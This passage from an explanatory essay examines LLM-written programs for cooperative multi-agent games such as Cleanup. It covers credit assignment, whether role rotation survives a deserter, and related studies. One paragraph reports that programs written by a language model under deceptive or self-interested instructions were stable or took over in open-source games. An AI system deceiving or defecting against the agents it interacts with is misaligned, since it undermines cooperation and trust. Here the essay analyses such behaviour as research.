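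Gallego compared the programs with a reinforcement learner, which ended with an efficiency of −0.16 in Cleanup. Gallego attributes this result to the difficulty of crediting cleaning for later harvests. But the learner used a simple table of eight hand-made features and trained for only 1,000 episodes, while the programs saw the whole map. Neither study tried inequity aversion or evolved rewards. Researchers could test whether a language model can trace a delayed harm from scores by hiding the source code and giving the model an unfamiliar game in which a neutrally named action does damage much later.

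Working out which of the search's edits changed the score is itself a credit assignment problem. Across all twelve runs, the outer model made 93 attempts after the starting versions, and 46 failed to beat the best score. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* identifies a cause for 23 of these failures, such as rewriting a policy that already worked or giving the inner model too many hints. Another three were deliberate repeats to measure chance variation, and the other 20 were edits that seemed sensible but scored lower. The study doesn't remove the successful edits one at a time, so it is unclear how much the rotation, the strips of orchard and the new functions each contributed.

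### If one participant replaced its program

In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, one program controls every agent, so cooperation means coordinating the group toward a goal the designer chose. The paper acknowledges that its solutions are not equilibria reached by self-interested agents. It leaves agents with different programs to future work and doesn't test what happens if one participant replaces its program.

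The scores are enough to show that the fixed roles are not an equilibrium. The worst-off agent finished with −182 points and would have gained by quitting, since a program that stood still would finish with 0 as long as nobody fined it.

Rotation seems to have the same weakness. Suppose, using invented rates, that an agent earns 0.6 points per step while picking and loses 0.35 per step while cleaning. With 700 steps of picking and 300 of cleaning, it finishes with $700 \times 0.6 - 300 \times 0.35 = 315$ points, close to the average under Gemini's rotation. An agent that always picked at the same rate would earn 600. Skipping its cleaning turns would leave the river one cleaner short for 300 steps, but the agent would still score higher unless this cut its harvest by almost half.

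The published programs would do little to stop a deserter. The instructions behind the Gemini rotation forbid the fining beam, and programs that assign more cleaners as waste rises would have other agents do the deserter's share of the work.

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) studies games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's code. A Nash equilibrium of such a game is called a program equilibrium. The researchers had a language model write programs for two players under cooperative, deceptive or purely self-interested instructions, then calculated how common each type of instruction would become if the more successful ones spread. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population with cooperative instructions was stable, but so was one with deceptive instructions. In the coin game, where a player loses 2 points when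 the other player takes their coin, the self-interested instructions took over.

Larger groups do worse still. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, had three language models write programs under either selfish or public-spirited instructions. They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and instructions of users with higher payoffs. In one of their games, taking too much from a shared stock reduces later harvests:

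| Group size in the shared-stock game | Users with public-spirited instructions | Welfare (0% = worst possible, 100% = best) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 56% | 91% |
| 64 | 19% | 15% |

The models had information about how the stock regrows, so ignorance of the delayed harm probably doesn't explain the collapse in large groups. Users copied whatever benefited the individual, and in a group of 64 each player bears only a small part of the damage it does. The programs also received only the number of players who had cooperated in the previous round, so they couldn't single out a defector.

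The method in *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) could help test whether the rotation in Cleanup is an equilibrium. A language model writes the best reply it can to the programs other players are using, the reply joins the pool of programs, and the process repeats. Hennes and colleagues tried this only in two-player rock-paper-scissors and poker, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In Cleanup, the model could write a reply to nine copies of the rotation program. If its agent earned more than it would by taking its turn at cleaning, the rotation would not be an equilibrium.

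The outer loop could then search for a program that still scores well when one participant deserts. Such a program could identify deserters because it has access to every agent's position and can calculate whose turn it is. In the illustration, deserting gains 285 points, so six fines of 50 would cancel the gain while reducing the other agents' combined score by 6.
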